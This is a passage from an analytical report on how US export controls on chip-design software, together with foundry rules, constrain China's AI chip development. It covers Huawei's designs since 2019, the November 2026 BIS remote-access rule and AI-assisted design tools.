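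The changes BIS summarizes in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, mainly restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers and sales of such chips to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. They include no new license requirement for chip-design software, but one of them can make it harder for a designer that has the software to find a foundry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that foundries must presume an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-center chip if its designer lacks approved or authorized status. The rule leaves foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

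## How far control of design software limits China's AI chips

Control over chip-design tools gives the US power over China's AI chips only if Chinese companies cannot design good processors without them. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists cutting China off from high-end chips and stopping it from designing its own among the goals of the October 2022 chip controls. Supporters of such controls call products that China depends on "chokepoints". FDD (2025), a Washington policy institute, argues that closing the right chokepoints raises China's costs and delays its AI. It names chips, networks, advanced memory and model know-how as chokepoints, but not design software.

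### How dependent Chinese designers are

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA together held more than 70% of China's EDA market in mid-2025, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Other estimates from that summer were nearer 80%. Chinese vendors and smaller foreign suppliers shared the rest. The 40-day restriction showed that BIS can impose controls on all three companies within a week.

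Empyrean, the largest Chinese vendor, had revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) in 2024, roughly a ninth of Synopsys and Cadence's combined revenue in China in their 2024 fiscal years. It is strongest in tools for analog circuits and display panels. When it listed its shares in 2022, its circuit simulator supported 5-nanometer processes, but most of its other analog tools supported processes only down to 28 nanometers. An AI processor is mostly digital logic, and its designers need synthesis, layout and signoff programs that all support the same process, so a good simulator alone is not enough.

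In early 2023, Huawei said that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nanometers and above. The tools did not cover the 7-nanometer process Huawei uses for its own AI chips. Chinese vendors have had more than three years to improve their tools since then, but the foreign firms' market share suggests that few designers had switched to Chinese tools by mid-2025.

The tools also depend on data from foundries. This dependence favors foreign vendors most when a Chinese company has its chips made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, because TSMC prepares its process design kits with those vendors well before a new process enters production. The Chinese foundry SMIC can give its process data directly to Empyrean or Huawei, so foreign vendors have less control over chips that are both designed and made in China.

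Updates matter because each new process brings layout rules and electrical effects that older software does not model. But Chinese foundries lack the most advanced equipment and move to new processes slowly. The restrictions that slow SMIC therefore also keep old copies of the software useful for longer, since commercial tools already handled 7-nanometer designs in 2019.

A cutoff would therefore take effect at different speeds:

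| When | What a cutoff stops |
|---|---|
| At once | New tools and design IP, downloads, bug fixes, help from the vendor |
| Over one to three years | Software whose license keys expire, and designs for processes that older versions do not support |
| Not at all | Manufacture of finished designs, software under perpetual licenses, circuit blocks already delivered, emulators that still work |

If renewals of two- and three-year licenses are spread evenly, between a third and a half come due in the first year. A large processor can take two years or more to design, so the number of AI chips in Chinese data centers might not change until well after that.

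### Rules for advanced chips

BIS withdrew its 2025 letters, but older rules still restrict design tools for AI chips. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Cambricon in December 2022, and Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. All four design AI processors, and none can legally get American tools without a license. A countrywide ban on tools would add little to the restrictions on these companies. It would mainly affect designers that BIS has not listed, many of which make chips for phones, cars and household goods.

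BIS has also restricted software by the type of transistor it helps design. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage as transistors shrink. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes this structure as key to processes of 3 nanometers and below. Since October 14, 2022, software "specially designed" for such chips has required a license for export to China under a new classification, ECCN 3D006. The control covers tools that turn a design's code into the file sent to the foundry and tools that optimize the design's power or timing.

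The controlled software is hard to separate from the rest, because vendors sell general tools in modules and may add support for a new transistor as one feature among many. BIS acknowledged the difficulty and asked companies which features were particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits. The rule also allows Chinese companies to design very advanced chips that use the older fin-shaped transistors. In May 2025, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi introduced its own processor of this kind, made on a 3-nanometer TSMC process. Chinese foundries do not mass-produce gate-all-around chips, so for now the control mostly affects Chinese companies that want their chips made abroad on the newest processes.

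A December 2024 rule applies more directly to AI chips made in China. BIS (2024) clarified in the EAR that a seller needs a license for design software or technology if it knows the customer will use it on an "advanced-node" chip that will be made in China. For logic chips, that broadly means processes of 16 or 14 nanometers and below. Cadence may therefore sell an unlisted Chinese company ordinary tools for a 28-nanometer car chip, but needs a license if it knows they are for a 7-nanometer AI processor that SMIC will make. The vendor usually learns from the customer what the chip is and who will make it, and the customer may hide the truth, as NUDT did when it bought under the name CSCC.

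BIS also addressed license keys at the same time. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys*, Section 734.19 of the EAR gives a key, including one that renews an existing license, the same classification and license requirements as the software it unlocks. A key that unlocks hardware is classified under the corresponding software code. If the software now needs an export license, a vendor therefore needs one to provide a renewal key, even if the original sale didn't require one.

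Remote use is harder to control. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS has historically held that a company is not exporting software when it lets foreigners use it on the company's US server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The November 2026 rule narrows that position for computing power in data centers but does not overturn it. So a Chinese designer might use some tools through the cloud that it could not legally install.

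### What Huawei has designed since 2019

Huawei is the best test of how much the tools matter, because it lost them and its main foundry at different times. It lost legal access to new American design software in May 2019 but still released the Kirin 9000, a phone processor made on TSMC's 5-nanometer process, in October 2020. TSMC had stopped shipping to Huawei that September, after BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign foundries make for the company with American technology. Huawei then went almost three years without a comparable new phone chip. The gap ended in August 2023 with the Kirin 9000s, which SMIC made on its 7-nanometer process, according to Live in the Future's *The U.S. Banned China From Buying Advanced Chips*, a blog post critical of the controls.

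The timing suggests that losing the foundry hurt Huawei much more than losing the tools. Huawei had probably begun designing the Kirin 9000 before the listing, with software it already had, which weakens the comparison. But the Kirin 9000s came four years after the listing, and Huawei has also released new AI processors, the Ascend 910B and 910C. In September 2025 it announced more Ascend chips for 2026 through 2028.

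Huawei has not disclosed which tools it used for these designs. Its 2023 announcement covered only tools for 14 nanometers and above, so its engineers may have combined Chinese programs with older American ones. The software it downloaded from Cadence after the listing mostly came without keys.

A company that has lost access could also use forged license keys. In 2019, Synopsys sued InnoGrit, a chip start-up with operations in California and Shanghai, alleging that it had run Synopsys tools with counterfeit keys. It is unclear how common this is in China, and lawsuits reveal only the cases that vendors detect. An unlicensed user gets no help from the vendor when a tool fails on a difficult design, but can run as many copies as its computers can handle.

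### Whether the controls created their own substitutes

In September 2026, several outlets reported that US controls had helped China remove its chokepoints. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* traces the claim to Morgan Stanley data in a *South China Morning Post* article. The bank classified 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings targeted an area where China depends on foreign technology, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to the semiconductor supply chain. Under a broader definition, the share contributing to self-sufficiency rose from 41% to about 60%.

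These figures measure which companies sold shares, but they don't measure whether those companies' products can replace foreign ones. Government policy also influences who gets to list. Deloitte's *Mainland and HK IPO markets 2025 review 2026 outlook* notes that Chinese listing reviews emphasize a company's fit with national strategies, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) describes Beijing's push to bolster chip and AI listings. The share of chip suppliers could rise because of those preferences even if the suppliers had made little technical progress.

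A more serious objection is that China might have built these companies anyway. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* points out that Chinese leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and have since spent heavily to replace foreign suppliers, including suppliers of design software. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China came to lead in solar panels and electric cars without comparable foreign export controls to push it, so keeping trade open might not have preserved the American lead in chips either.

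The controls have probably still changed what Chinese customers buy. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, the controls helped convince Chinese firms that they had to become self-sufficient, and Huawei executives have openly acknowledged the role of US policy. A Chinese start-up selling a layout program needs customers willing to test it on real chips, and few would take that risk while they could rely on Cadence. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

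A short ban on design software may be the worst choice, because it shows customers that they need alternatives and then leaves them time to find some. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes US policy as caught between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement. The 2025 letters were much closer to the transactional approach.

### Control at the foundry

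A foundry is in some ways a better place than an EDA vendor to enforce a limit on AI chips, because it receives the complete layout and must make every wafer. An EDA vendor may never see the designs made with its software, and the software can be copied, unlike a factory for 5-nanometer chips.

Foundries can still be wrong about who their customer is. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC. TSMC had supplied matching chips to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for foundries and chip packagers.

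Under those checks, a foundry or packager must presume that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip for data centers. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* sets out three ways to overcome the presumption in the original rule:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer attests that the chip falls below the performance limit.
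- A foundry packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed countries and verifies its transistor count.
- A packaging company approved by BIS verifies the count.

The usual limit was 30 billion transistors, according to the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Nvidia's H100 has well over twice that many, while Xiaomi's 2025 phone processor has 19 billion. Small designers without approved status relied most on the packaging routes. BIS had approved 24 packaging companies worldwide, six of them South Korean.

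The rule of November 19, 2026 closes both packaging routes to designers that are located in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI processor into pieces that each fall below the transistor limit, and having them made in Taiwan or South Korea. Even if a chip from such a designer has a low transistor count, the foundry now needs a license unless the designer has approved or authorized status.

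A US government committee decides which designers to approve, so the government can now examine the company as well as the chip. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the application deadline from April 13 to December 31, 2026. Applicants may count as authorized for 180 days after that date. The restrictions also affect honest companies, since a Singaporean start-up designing an ordinary 12-nanometer chip loses the same routes as a Chinese front company.

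This rule does little to limit the chips that SMIC makes in China for Chinese designers. Those are limited mainly by manufacturing equipment. Chinese firms still cannot build the machines needed for the most advanced processes, according to an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire The China Innovation Paradox*. *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus, says SMIC has repeatedly pushed foreign machines past their rated specifications, but it also credits the controls with delaying China's access to the most advanced processes by several years. Memory is another constraint. In December 2024, BIS wrote that China's own AI chips relied on imported high-bandwidth memory, and it imposed controls on every such memory stack then in production.

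Manufacturing therefore limits China's AI chips more than design software does. Huawei kept designing processors after losing its American tools, but had no comparable substitute for TSMC. The domestic industry is still growing. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese chips will take 50% of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Part of that growth comes from limits on Nvidia's sales, so it doesn't show that Chinese chips have caught up.

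Design tools could become a tighter limit on China's AI chips if Chinese foundries learn to make gate-all-around chips. Designers' old copies of the software would no longer be enough, and they would need new tools from Chinese vendors.

### AI in the design tools

On September 30, 2026, Synopsys announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, an AI model meant to automate chip design and make it considerably faster. Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, said customers increasingly have to finish a whole chip design in less than a year. He also said the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI labs to make similar tools for China, according to 凤凰网's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Nikkei Asia interview. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so a Chinese version would need a different model.

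Cadence's Cerebrus, introduced in 2021, uses reinforcement learning to try many combinations of settings for synthesis and layout and keep those that give a faster or smaller chip. Its Verisium, from 2022, uses machine learning to find the causes of errors during testing. Both work alongside Cadence's other programs, so a Chinese customer still needs Cadence's software and license keys, and the rules on listed companies and advanced chips still apply.

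Such products could strengthen the chokepoint. If they cut design time in half, a company limited to older tools falls behind sooner than it would have in 2019. A vendor can also keep an AI model on its own servers, where customers cannot copy it, and cut off access immediately. But BIS may not treat that remote use as an export, so a customer barred from receiving the software could more easily get legal access to the service.

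AI could also help Chinese vendors catch up. The same Chinese report describes a widespread view that AI might replace the EDA software that Synopsys built its business on, although Synopsys expects AI to help raise its revenue by 15% in its 2027 fiscal year. Much of an established tool's value comes from methods its engineers refined over decades of difficult designs. A Chinese lab that trains a model to operate Synopsys's tools would learn something about how experts use them, and could later apply that knowledge to a model that operates Empyrean's. How much the lab learned would depend on what data Synopsys shared, and some of that data might require an export license.
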